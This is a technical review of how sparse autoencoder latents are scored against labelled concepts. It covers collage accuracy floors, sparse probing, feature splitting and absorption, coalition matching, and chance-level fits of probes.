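The TopK SAE has its lowest raw accuracy of all twelve datasets on flowers, at 0.773, but also its highest rescaled score. Relative to the floor, that accuracy is about as good as the A-SAE's 0.890 on cocktails. Raw accuracies are therefore not comparable between datasets with different numbers of objects, and averaging them over all twelve mixes different scales.

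Averaged over all twelve datasets, the rescaled scores are 0.22 for the TopK SAE and 0.77 for the A-SAE. The gap in raw accuracy is only 13 percentage points. The rescaled scores don't depend very strongly on the inferred counts. If the animals set had 16 objects and no empty label, its floor would be 0.75 and the two scores would be 0.16 and 0.77.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Archetypal SAEs*, a blog post about the work, that standard SAEs do "a decent job" on the collages but often fuse different objects. The rescaled scores suggest that "decent" is generous, at least if the goal is to give each object its own latent.

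### Which images set the latent and the threshold

The formula contains a maximum, so choosing the latent and threshold on the same images used to score them inflates the result, an effect known as selection optimism. Fel and colleagues describe the search over percentiles but do not say whether they run it on the training or the test collages.

The public code doesn't settle the question either. Fel and colleagues trained their SAEs with the Overcomplete library. Its documentation of evaluation functions, the Kempner Institute's *Metrics for Dictionary Learning*, covers reconstruction, sparsity and dictionary similarity, but lists no function for class accuracy. The library's front page, the Kempner Institute's *Overcomplete*, lists no notebook for the collages and marks the one on archetypal SAEs as "coming soon".

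If the search used the scored images, the threshold at the 100th percentile would always be available, and no dataset average could fall below the floor. Convex NMF on ResNet scores 0.8086 for cocktails, slightly below the floor of 0.8095 expected for 21 labels. If that label count is right, at least part of the choice probably used other images, such as the training half. This is weak evidence, because the shortfall is less than a tenth of a percentage point and the label count is itself an inference.

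### What might explain the archetypal lead

The benchmark doesn't isolate how much the archetypal constraint contributes to the A-SAE's high scores. Convex NMF also builds its atoms from weighted combinations of data points, yet it scores at the floor, so tying atoms to the data is evidently not enough by itself to produce high scores.

The starting point of training is another candidate. An A-SAE's atoms begin as k-means centres, whereas a TopK SAE's usually begin as random values. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) showed that this difference matters for the stability result. Two runs of an A-SAE begin with identical atoms, so their agreement at the end does not show that training brought them together. When Brzozowski and Chung started the runs from different random atoms on the small language model Pythia-160m, the archetypal constraint gave no advantage. After 50 million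 tokens, the average distance from an atom in one run to its nearest match in the other was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for TopK SAEs.

Brzozowski and Chung explicitly leave open whether the constraint has other benefits, and they did not test class accuracy. The same control would still be informative for the collages. If a TopK SAE started from k-means centres also scored about 0.95, the starting point would explain the high score. The poor k-means score doesn't rule this out, because it may be due to the restricted code rather than the centres. Brzozowski and Chung also found that neither the public notebook nor the library standardises the activations, although Fel and colleagues report doing so in their paper. Anyone who repeats the benchmark should try it with and without standardisation.

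The geometry of collages is another reason for caution. If the pooled activation of a collage is roughly the average of the activations of its four objects, then "dog" makes up at most a quarter of any activation in the training data. A-SAE atoms are weighted averages of these activations, so no atom can point purely to "dog". If a latent still detects dogs accurately, much of that accuracy must come from the encoder. Stable atoms also don't guarantee a stable code. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well with the same atoms while activating different latents.

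### Latents that the formula misjudges

The formula gives credit only when high values of a latent mean "present". A latent that is −1 on every collage with a dog and 0 on all others separates them perfectly, but no threshold of the form z > λ gives it a score above the floor. This can't happen in a standard SAE, whose latents are never negative. PCA latents can take either sign, and the choice of sign is arbitrary. Reversing a latent and its atom together leaves the reconstruction unchanged but can change the benchmark score. Nelson and colleagues discuss SAEs with signed latents, in which a single latent can stand for two opposite concepts. The formula could credit such a latent for at most the concept on the positive side.

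K-means has a different disadvantage: its code marks only one cluster per image. Even if every cluster corresponded perfectly to one object, the code could mark only one of the four objects in a collage, and the average accuracy would be 1 − 3/c. With c = 17 objects, that is 0.82, or 0.25 after rescaling. Its low scores therefore provide little evidence about whether the cluster centres are meaningful.

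The formula allows two objects to share a latent. With 17 animals, for example, one latent might be active whenever a collage contains a dog or a cat. As a dog detector, it is right on every collage with a dog but wrong on the quarter of dogless collages that contain a cat. Its accuracy is 4/17 + (13/17 × 3/4) = 0.81, and its accuracy as a cat detector is the same. The TopK SAE's latents average 0.79 on DINOv2's animals, slightly worse than latents that are each active for exactly two animals.

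Adding a third animal to the latent removes the remaining credit. A latent for "dog, cat or horse" is active on 45% of dogless collages, so using it as a dog detector would give only 66% accuracy. The search gets a better result with the highest threshold, which classifies every collage as "absent". The latent then scores 0.765, the same as one that never responds, although it carries plenty of information about dogs.

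Finally, the benchmark assumes that the researcher knows how many factors there are. With 17 latents for 17 animals, a decomposition that uses one latent for something else, such as the arrangement of the collage, has too few left to give every animal its own. Dictionaries in ordinary use are also much larger. Fel and colleagues usually train five latents per activation coordinate, or 3,840 for DINOv2's 768 coordinates. A class may then be split over several latents, and the formula would score only the best one.

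### Alternatives to raw accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the simplest fix. It averages two rates, the share of collages with the object that the latent marks "present" and the share of collages without it that the latent marks "absent". A latent that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, however many objects there are. AUC has the same baseline, and a value well below 0.5 shows that the latent is reversed, which the original formula would miss. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called AURA, which ranks neurons in language models by AUC to decide which ones to dampen.

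For rare classes, precision and recall are often more informative. Precision is the share of "present" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the object's appearances that the latent finds. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that, on artificial data, the number of latents active at once controls a trade-off between the two. Average precision, a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall across all thresholds in one number. Its baseline is the frequency of the class, here 4/17 or 0.24, so it still varies with the number of objects.

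Fereidouni and colleagues propose a measure that compares whole distributions. For k concepts, let fᵢ be the distribution of a latent's values on inputs with concept i, and let M be the average of these distributions. With H for entropy, the separability of the latent is

D = √( (H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k )

This is the Jensen–Shannon distance, scaled from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Every concept has equal weight, so class frequencies don't affect the result. Whether the latent is high or low for the concept doesn't affect it either.

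The following table compares the measures on five invented on-off latents as detectors of "dog" among 17 animals. In the Jensen–Shannon column, the two concepts are "dog" and "no dog". For on-off latents, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

| The latent is active on | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Average precision | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collages | 0.765 | 0.500 | 0.24 | 0 |
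| Collages with a dog, cat or horse | 0.765 | 0.775 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Collages with a dog or cat | 0.809 | 0.875 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| A quarter of the collages with a dog | 0.824 | 0.625 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| All collages with a dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raw accuracy ranks the latent that misses three quarters of the dogs above the one that confuses dogs with cats, while the other measures reverse this order. A researcher who wants to trust a latent whenever it is active may prefer the first, because it is never wrong when active, but a researcher who wants to find every dog needs the second. Reporting precision and recall separately would let readers decide which latent suits their purpose.

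Fereidouni and colleagues average D over all the latents in a layer. On news articles in four categories, the average was 0.366 for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B, 0.650 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.709 for one with about 65,000. This average measures how well a typical latent separates the categories, whereas the collage benchmark of Fel and colleagues looks for one good latent per class. Fereidouni and colleagues also set D to 1 whenever all of a latent's activations come from a single concept. If zeros don't count as activations, the latent that finds only a quarter of the dogs would get a perfect score. Latents that are rarely active can benefit from this rule, which may account for part of the SAEs' advantage.

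### Tests that involve the atoms

All of these measures use only the code. *SynthSAEBench* also provides the true features behind its artificial data, so researchers can test the benchmarks themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a "perfect oracle" that returns the true features, along with deliberately damaged SAEs. Some have random weights, and one has its atoms shuffled among the latents. This shuffling ruins the reconstruction but leaves every code unchanged, so a collage score could not distinguish the shuffled SAE from the original.

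*Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that involves both codes and atoms. Roberts and colleagues built similar collages from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with one picture per class. The floor under the accuracy formula would be 0.60. For two collages that differ in one object, they removed each one's distinctive latent from its activation and added the other's. If the latents represent the objects, this swap should in effect turn each collage into the other and leave their similarity unchanged. The median change in cosine similarity was within 10%. But a swap that altered nothing would also leave the similarity unchanged, so this is weak evidence that the latents match the objects. In a second test, they removed latents for shared objects from one collage of each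 pair. Cosine similarity fell in 91 to 95% of cases, which at least shows that these latents contribute to what the collages have in common.

Fel and colleagues' plausibility score goes to the other extreme and uses atoms without any examples. It requires a network whose last layer is a linear classifier, with a weight vector vⱼ for each of its C classes:

Plausibility = (1/C) Σⱼ maxᵢ vⱼ·dᵢ

For each class, the score takes the atom whose direction is closest to that of the classifier's weights. A score of 1 means perfect alignment for every class. The score requires no thresholds and doesn't depend on class frequencies.

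With 32,000 atoms on ResNet, the TopK SAE scores 0.31, the A-SAE 0.61 and the best RA-SAE 0.62. On ConvNeXt, another image network, the scores are 0.17, 0.40 and 0.56. The archetypal variants don't always score higher than the TopK SAE. With 512 atoms on ConvNeXt, the RA-SAE with the largest offset scores 0.12 and the TopK SAE 0.17.

Even random atoms would score above zero on this measure, because the best of many will point slightly towards any given weight vector. For 32,000 random directions in ConvNeXt's 2,048 dimensions, the expected best match is about 0.09, so the TopK SAE's 0.17 is modest. A larger dictionary has more chances of a match, so comparisons are fair only between dictionaries of the same size.

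A perfect dictionary can still score below 1. Suppose flowers add the direction (1, 0) to an activation and greenery adds (0.6, 0.8). To detect flowers regardless of the greenery, the classifier needs weights perpendicular to the greenery direction, such as (0.8, −0.6). The inner product of these weights with the true flower atom is only 0.8. The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction the concept adds, but the plausibility score treats the two as the same.

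Plausibility comes closer than collage accuracy to showing what a network uses. The classifier computes its score for class j from vⱼ·x, so adding one unit of atom dᵢ to the activation x changes that score by exactly vⱼ·dᵢ. An atom that aligns well with the "flower" weights will therefore push the network towards answering "flower". Labelled examples are still needed to test whether the encoder activates the corresponding latent on pictures of flowers.

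## How many features a probe may combine

The collage benchmark scores each class using only its best latent. A full-code probe may use every latent, often tens of thousands, and k-sparse probes cover the range in between. The meaning of a high score depends on how many latents are allowed.

At k = 1, a high score means that a single latent isolates the class, at least on the test examples. A person could tell whether an image shows a flower by checking that latent. At k = 5, a high score means that a few latents together identify the class, and the person needs to know which five to check and how to weight them. When the probe uses every latent, a high score means only that the class is linearly recoverable. Thousands of latents may each contribute only a little evidence, as with the rotated code.

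### Selecting the latents and fitting the probe

Trying every possible set of latents is impractical, since an SAE with 16,000 latents has about 10¹⁹ sets of five. Researchers therefore rank the latents first and then fit the probe to the top k. The ranking that Karvonen and colleagues use is the difference in class means on the training examples:

sᵢ = | average of zᵢ on positives − average of zᵢ on negatives |

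This method is fast, but it evaluates each latent separately. It also favours latents with large values, because doubling a latent's values doubles sᵢ without improving how well the latent separates the classes.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, rank latents with an L1 regression instead. They fit a logistic regression to all the latents at once and add 0.01 Σ|wᵢ| to its loss, which pushes most of the weights to zero. Because the regression fits the weights together, a latent that only repeats information from the others tends to get little weight. They keep the k latents with the largest weights and fit a new probe to them. Both groups build on Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who found that the difference in means worked about as well as more complex methods.

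### A flower class split over three latents

Feature splitting occurs when a small dictionary has one latent for a general concept, such as "flower", and a larger dictionary has several latents for its varieties, such as "rose", "tulip" and "daisy".

Suppose a test set has 100 roses, 100 tulips, 100 daisies and 300 images without flowers. An SAE has one latent for each kind of flower, with the value 1 on that kind and 0 on everything else. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R into one number:

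F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Latents in the probe | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Rose, tulip | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Rose, tulip, daisy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three latents together detect every flower, but the best single latent detects only a third of them. Its accuracy of 0.67, against a floor of 0.5, might wrongly suggest that the SAE barely represents flowers.

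The result also depends on how the latents are selected. Suppose the SAE has a fourth latent, for greenery, with the value 1 on 90% of the images of each kind of flower and on half of the other images. Its class means differ by 0.4, while those of each flower latent differ by 0.33. Ranking the latents by this difference puts greenery first, so a probe with k = 3 uses the greenery latent and two of the flower latents. It misses the third kind of flower, which limits its accuracy to 0.83, and it needs k = 4 to reach 1. An L1 regression with a weak penalty would give the three flower latents large weights and greenery a small one, so it would select the flower latents at k = 3.

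### Sparse probing in SAEBench

The sparse-probing test in SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five collections of text. The tasks are to recognise a person's profession from a biography, the product category or sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a parliamentary text, the programming language of a file, and the topic of a news article. Each task has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. Karvonen and colleagues cut each text to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and average each latent over the tokens before selecting latents and fitting the probe. They skip the first 150 characters of program files, a crude way to keep out licence notices.

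They use three values of k but concentrate on k = 1, because a concept is easiest to interpret when it has one latent. They acknowledge that a network may itself spread a concept over several directions, which would make a larger k more appropriate.

All the SAEs clearly beat a baseline of 0.65 from reading k coordinates of the original activation in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. (At least 20% of the examples in each task are positive. Always answering "negative" would score 0.80 on a task with exactly 20%, so the test sets can't all have been that unbalanced.) But the scores varied little across designs, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Gao and colleagues had earlier called a similar measure "quite noisy" even with 61 datasets, so small differences between SAEs on this test mean little.

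SAEs rank differently by probe accuracy than by reconstruction. The best results at k = 1 came from basic ReLU SAEs with about 65,000 latents. More than 200 of these were active at once, which is more than usual, and the ReLU design was the worst at preserving the model's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries from coarse to fine, were close to the best among SAEs with 20 to 200 active latents, although they reconstruct slightly less well than some other designs.

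### Absorption

Absorption is a related problem in which a general latent does not activate where a specific one does. A "flower" latent might be active on tulips and daisies but not on roses, because the "rose" latent already includes the flower direction.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let f₁ be the direction for "flower" and f₂ the direction that a rose adds, at right angles to each other and both of length 1. A rose then has the activation f₁ + f₂, and any other flower has f₁. An SAE can reconstruct a rose with two latents, one for each direction. It can also use a single latent with the atom f₁ + f₂ and switch off the flower latent on roses. Chanin and colleagues prove that the second solution has a lower loss. They describe partial solutions by a number δ from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

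flower latent on a rose = 1 − δ, rose latent on a rose = 1, rose atom = f₂ + δf₁

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the average sum of the two latents is

p(rose)(2 − δ) + p(other flower)

which falls as δ rises. If 10% of images are roses and 20% are other flowers, it drops from 0.4 to 0.3. This proof lets the rose atom become longer than 1, which designers usually forbid. With atoms of unit length, the rose latent has to take the value √(1 + δ²) instead. The sum on a rose is then (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls, from 2 to 1.41.

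Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption in a small experiment by training an SAE with four latents on data built from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one direction appeared only together with a second, more general one, the latent for the general direction did not activate on examples containing both. Absorption was often partial when the strength of the general direction varied. In one case, the general latent was 1.00 when its direction appeared alone and 0.22 when the specific direction was also present. A single-latent score with a threshold of 0.5 would miss such examples, but a threshold of 0.1 would catch them.

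### First letters in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using the first letters of tokens, which have unambiguous labels. They tested hundreds of published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, looking for the latent that best matched a linear probe trained on the activation for each letter. The probes did better than every SAE's letter latents. SAEs with few active latents tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, and those with many active latents tended to show the reverse.

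One SAE for the model's third layer has a latent that appears to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not activate on the token "short", although the linear probe classifies this token correctly and the model can spell it. A latent for variants of the word "short" activates instead. This latent's atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But its value on "short" is about five times the main latent's usual value, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction.

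Removing the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. The effect almost vanished when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent's atom. The reconstruction therefore still encodes that "short" starts with S, but in a latent that a person would label "short".

The same experiments also showed ordinary splitting. One SAE has separate latents for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and an upper-case "L", and a probe on both does clearly better than a probe on either alone. Chanin and colleagues count a split whenever increasing k by one raises F1 by more than 0.03, a threshold they chose after seeing that clear splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same rule and also requires an F1 above 0.4 before it treats a latent as representing a letter.

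This rule can miss absorption. A latent that makes no false alarms and misses 5% of the positives has an F1 of 0.974, so another latent can raise it by at most 0.026. The missing tokens may also be spread over dozens of word-specific latents, each of which adds almost nothing. Chanin and colleagues therefore measure absorption separately:

1. They find the main latents for a letter with the splitting rule.
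2. They collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent but the linear probe is correct.
3. They estimate how strongly each latent affects the model's answer for each such token.
4. They count the token as absorbed if one latent has a much larger effect than any other and its atom points at least slightly in the probe's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the linear probe correctly assigns to the letter. Every SAE tested showed absorption, and rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The true rates are probably higher than those measured, because the method does not count partial absorption or cases in which several latents share the missing direction.

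SAEBench's version of the test covers these cases by measuring how much of the probe's direction comes from the main latents and how much from the others. Absorption grew with dictionary size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other designs, but after they improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most. They attribute the earlier result to a large number of latents that never activated, so a low absorption score can be a sign of a poorly trained SAE.

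### Matching a class to a coalition of latents

A k-sparse probe can give its latents any weights, including negative ones, which can make it hard to say what the combination means. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, allow only a simple "or": the class counts as present if any latent in a chosen group, or coalition, is active. Their method, fully-binary matching pursuit, builds the coalition as follows:

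1. Treat each latent as "on" for an image if its value is above zero. Set the target to all the images that have the label.
2. Choose the latent that best matches the target.
3. Remove from the target the images on which this latent is on.
4. Add the latent to the coalition if this raises the coalition's F1 on the original labels. Otherwise stop.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the coalition reaches its maximum size.

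Step 3 makes the method look for latents that cover what the coalition still misses. For step 2, Klotz and colleagues recommend a variant of F1 with β = 0.5, which gives more weight to precision:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

The flower example shows why this helps. Under ordinary F1, greenery scores 0.75 and each flower latent scores 0.50, so the method selects greenery first. Greenery adds 150 false alarms, and combining it with more latents using "or" cannot remove them, so F1 reaches only 0.80 with all four latents. With β = 0.5, each flower latent scores 0.71 and greenery scores 0.68. The method then selects the three flower latents in turn and reaches an F1 of 1.

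Klotz and colleagues tested four SAE designs on two sets of photographs, one of birds with 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape, and one of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. Larger dictionaries match labels better by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Coalitions of up to three latents consistently beat the best single latent. On activations from the image model CLIP, their adjusted F1 depended on dictionary size as follows. (BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs rather than for each one.)

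| SAE design | Bird attributes | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 latents, then falls | Stable or rising at larger sizes |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256, then falls | Stable or rising at larger sizes |
| TopK | Rises to 2,048, lower at 4,096 | Rises, then levels off |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | Rises to about 2,048, then levels off |

As dictionary size increased for JumpReLU SAEs on birds, the score of the best single latent fell slowly, while the coalition score rose over most of the range. Splitting would produce this pattern.

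Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per coalition, but most coalitions were small. In a TopK SAE, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer latents, and very few needed more than ten. They suggest that an SAE has not properly learned an attribute that needs so many latents.

They also compared their method to taking the k latents with the highest individual F1. For a Matryoshka SAE on everyday scenes with k = 10, this simpler method scored 0.08 with 256 latents and 0.16 with 2,048, while matching pursuit scored 0.34 and 0.40. Part of this gap must come from matching pursuit's stopping rule, since the simpler method has to include all ten latents and all their false positives. A logistic regression on the same ten could give the unhelpful ones weights near zero.

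An "or" also can't express a combination that requires two latents to be active at once. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a "striped belly", which an SAE represents with one latent for stripes and one for the belly. A coalition of these two would be on for any bird with stripes anywhere and any bird whose belly is visible. A k-sparse probe can represent the combination by adding the two values and using a threshold that neither reaches alone. A class may therefore get a low matching score because it is a conjunction, even if two latents are enough to identify it.

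### Letting the full code set k

Instead of fixing k in advance, a researcher can look for the smallest k that does nearly as well as the whole code. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, does this to find latents for objects in the image generator SDXL-Turbo. An automatic segmentation model marks the object in each generated image, so every patch of the image is a positive or negative example. Baker ranks latents by their share of total latent activity on the object, minus their share on other objects, and then chooses

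k = the smallest k ≤ 64 with acc(top k) ≥ 0.95 × acc(all latents)

If no k up to 64 meets the target, the method uses 64. It finds k by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about six or seven probes rather than 64. This assumes that accuracy never falls as k grows, and Baker logs every value tried so that others can check. In the flower example without greenery, the accuracies with one, two and three latents are 0.67, 0.83 and 1, and the target is 0.95, so the rule selects three latents.

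The rule has a weakness when positive patches are rare. If the object covers 10% of the patches, the floor is 0.90. A full-code probe with an accuracy of 0.94 gives a target of 0.893, which is below the floor, so a probe that always predicts "no" would meet it with a single useless latent. Requiring 95% of the improvement over the floor would raise the target to 0.938 and avoid this problem.

### How the choice of k changes a ranking

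In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) report the area under the precision-recall curve for probes on one and five latents, averaged over the classes of six image datasets. Their method, ConSDL, calculates the best sparse code for each input separately instead of using an encoder. All the decompositions below have 12,288 latents, with about 128 active at a time.

| Method | CLIP, k = 1 | CLIP, k = 5 | DINOv2, k = 1 | DINOv2, k = 5 |
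|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| TopK SAE | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| MP-SAE | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| iSAE | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

On CLIP, ConSDL is most accurate when the probe uses one latent (k = 1), and MP-SAE is most accurate when it uses five (k = 5). The change is largest for iSAE, which is far behind every other method at k = 1 but overtakes the Matryoshka SAE at k = 5. Its codes evidently spread much of the class information across a few latents, with no single latent containing it all. A researcher who saw only the k = 1 results would wrongly conclude that iSAE had largely failed to represent the classes.

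The differences are smaller on 113 language tasks, which Choi and colleagues score by AUC. For the small model Pythia-160M, the methods' AUCs range from 0.67 to 0.73 at k = 1 and from 0.74 to 0.80 at k = 5. Going from one latent to five thus affects AUC at least as much as the choice of method.

### Concepts that no single latent can match

Some classes need several latents because of their shape in activation space. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a class only if such a boundary separates that class from everything else. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, tested this with clusters of points in two dimensions. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a linearly separable cluster but at most 0.5 on one that was not. Their own design, SpaDE, uses the distance between the activation and a set of learned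 points, and its best latents reached 1 on both clusters. On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, SpaDE's best latents also matched the classes most closely, with an F1 of 1 for a few, including French horns and gas pumps.

In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a blog post about this work, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) go further and write that if a concept doesn't fit an SAE's assumptions, "the latent unit will never activate for it". Their experiment supports a weaker claim, since ReLU latents do activate on the difficult cluster, but also on its neighbours. A probe that combines several of these latents may still identify the cluster.

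For example, Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle in a plane. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on the circle and text that mentions no day lies at its centre. A straight line can separate at most four of the days from the centre, so the best ReLU latent with no false alarms for "mentions a day" has a recall of 4/7 and an F1 of 0.73. With a second latent to cover the other three days, a probe with k = 2 is always right. The low score at k = 1 comes from the shape of the concept, so further training of a ReLU SAE would not fix it.

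Reconstructing a class can take many more latents than recognising it. Hindupur and colleagues built five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of the variance within a cluster only if it kept more latents active than the cluster had dimensions. One latent might still be enough to tell such a cluster from the others, but it would give almost no information about where in the cluster an activation lies.

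### Fragmentation or a different level of detail

One objection to multi-latent scores is that they hide fragmentation. Given enough latents, a probe will do well on any linearly recoverable class, whether the SAE has a dedicated latent for it or spreads it across the whole code. Fragmentation matters in practice because someone who wants to monitor or remove a concept has to find all the latents that carry it, and Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption can make that number much larger than expected.

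The usual reply is that single-latent scores penalise an SAE for using a different level of detail from the labeller's. In the flower example, the rose latent has an F1 of only 0.50 on the label "flower" but would score 1 on the label "rose". A single flower latent in another SAE would score 0.50 on "rose", because two thirds of the images that activate it would be tulips and daisies. Neither SAE represents the images incorrectly. Chanin and colleagues likewise say that splitting "starts with L" by upper and lower case is not necessarily harmful, since either level of detail may be more useful in a given context.

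A labeller's choice of how specific to make a concept can be arbitrary. Choi and colleagues found an atom for golden retrievers in a ConSDL dictionary with 3,072 latents, and six related atoms in the dictionary with 12,288, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. The ReLU and TopK SAEs had almost the same retriever atom at both sizes, so a single-latent test for "golden retriever" would probably favour them. Labels can also be too specific. Klotz and colleagues found latents matched to "orange upperparts" that were most active on orange birds, including some that are orange only underneath.

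The reply is persuasive for splits into kinds or parts that a person can name. It doesn't justify absorption, because no sensible set of labels includes "starts with S, except for 'short'". Finer labels can help distinguish these cases. If "flower" needs three latents, a researcher can score each one on roses, tulips and daisies. If each kind has its own latent that identifies it perfectly, that would show that the SAE has divided the class into kinds people already name. A latent that detects nearly all flowers but misses a scattered few suggests absorption, and the researcher can then check which latents are active on the missed images.

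## What a probe can achieve by chance

The more latents a probe can read or choose from, the better it can score on a decomposition that has learned nothing. A probe with many weights can fit labels that have no connection with the images, and a search through thousands of latents will find a few that match the labels by chance. Testing on new images exposes both problems. However, a random latent can still predict the class on new images, because it is computed from activations that contain information about the class.

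### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Suppose a researcher labels 2,000 images by tossing a coin, then fits a full-code probe to their codes, which have 16,384 latents. Let yᵢ be 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The probe fits every label if its weights w satisfy

zᵢ·w = yᵢ for every image i

Fitting all 2,000 labels exactly means solving 2,000 equations with 16,384 unknowns. If the codes are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for every possible labelling and gives 100% training accuracy, whatever the images show. This independence requires the SAE's cut-off at zero, because a purely linear encoder with 768 inputs could produce at most 769 linearly independent codes.

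A probe on the 768 raw coordinates has less freedom. Cover's theorem, which the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) presents, gives the probability that a linear probe can fit N random labels perfectly in d dimensions:

P(N, d) = 2^(1−N) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula equals the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 coin tosses. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds the points one at a time. If some boundary that fits the existing labels can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so both labels are possible. Otherwise only one label is possible. Passing through the point removes one of the boundary's degrees of freedom, so the number of possible labellings in d dimensions grows by the number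 for the existing points in d − 1 dimensions.

The probe's constant term adds one dimension, so d is 769 here. A perfect fit to random labels is certain for up to 769 images and has a probability of exactly one half at 1,538. The probability is 99.99% for 1,400 images and about 1 in 24,000 for 1,700. For 2,000 images it is practically zero, but a probe fitted by least squares would still get about 79% of the training labels right.

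Cover's theorem assumes that the points are in general position, with no special alignments among them. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that points lying on two linear subspaces can violate this assumption, and codes can violate it too. If only 600 of the 16,384 latents are ever active on the 2,000 images, the probe has at most 601 dimensions, so the length of the code can greatly overstate the probe's capacity.

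The threshold of 1,538 also holds only if the two labels are equally common. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, derived it for unequal labels and normally distributed inputs. If 90% of the labels are the same, a perfect fit becomes likely once the number of dimensions exceeds 25.5% of the number of examples, rather than 50%, which is 510 dimensions for 2,000 images. A one-vs-rest probe for one of ten equally common classes could therefore fit random labels perfectly even on the 768 raw coordinates.

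### Held-out accuracy and regularisation

None of this raises accuracy on new images. If their labels also come from coin tosses, every probe has an expected accuracy of 50% on them. Held-out accuracy is still informative about a large code, even though training accuracy is nearly useless as evidence.

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights, such as μ‖w‖², to the probe's loss. It is especially useful when a perfect fit exists, because logistic regression then has no best set of weights. Doubling weights that fit perfectly always lowers the loss. The penalty gives the probe a single best solution. The probe can still fit random training labels perfectly if the penalty is weak, but not if it is strong. On real labels, a suitable penalty often raises held-out accuracy, because the probe relies less on latents that matched the training labels by accident. The researcher should choose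 the penalty strength μ on images that are used neither for fitting nor for the final score.

### Picking the luckiest latent

A probe on a single latent has little capacity, so the risk of high accuracy by chance comes from searching thousands of latents for the best one. This selection optimism can be severe when there are few images.

A latent whose values are random and all different can perfectly separate five positive images from five negative ones by chance. This happens if its five highest values fall on the five positives. There are C(10, 5) = 252 equally likely ways to place those values, so the probability is 1/252. Among 16,384 such latents, about 65 will separate the classes perfectly on average. With ten positives and ten negatives, the probability falls to 1/184,756 and the expected number to 0.09.

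Perfect latents are only part of the problem, since near-perfect ones are more common. With n images of each kind and the best threshold, the probability that a random latent reaches an accuracy of at least (1 + k/n)/2 is

C(2n, n−k) / C(2n, n)

The following table applies this to 16,384 independent random latents. The last column gives the median accuracy of the best one.

| Positives and negatives | Expected number of perfect latents | Typical best accuracy |
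|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 65 | 1.00 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 50 and 50 | practically 0 | 0.72 |
| 500 and 500 | practically 0 | 0.57 |
| 2,000 and 2,000 | practically 0 | 0.54 |

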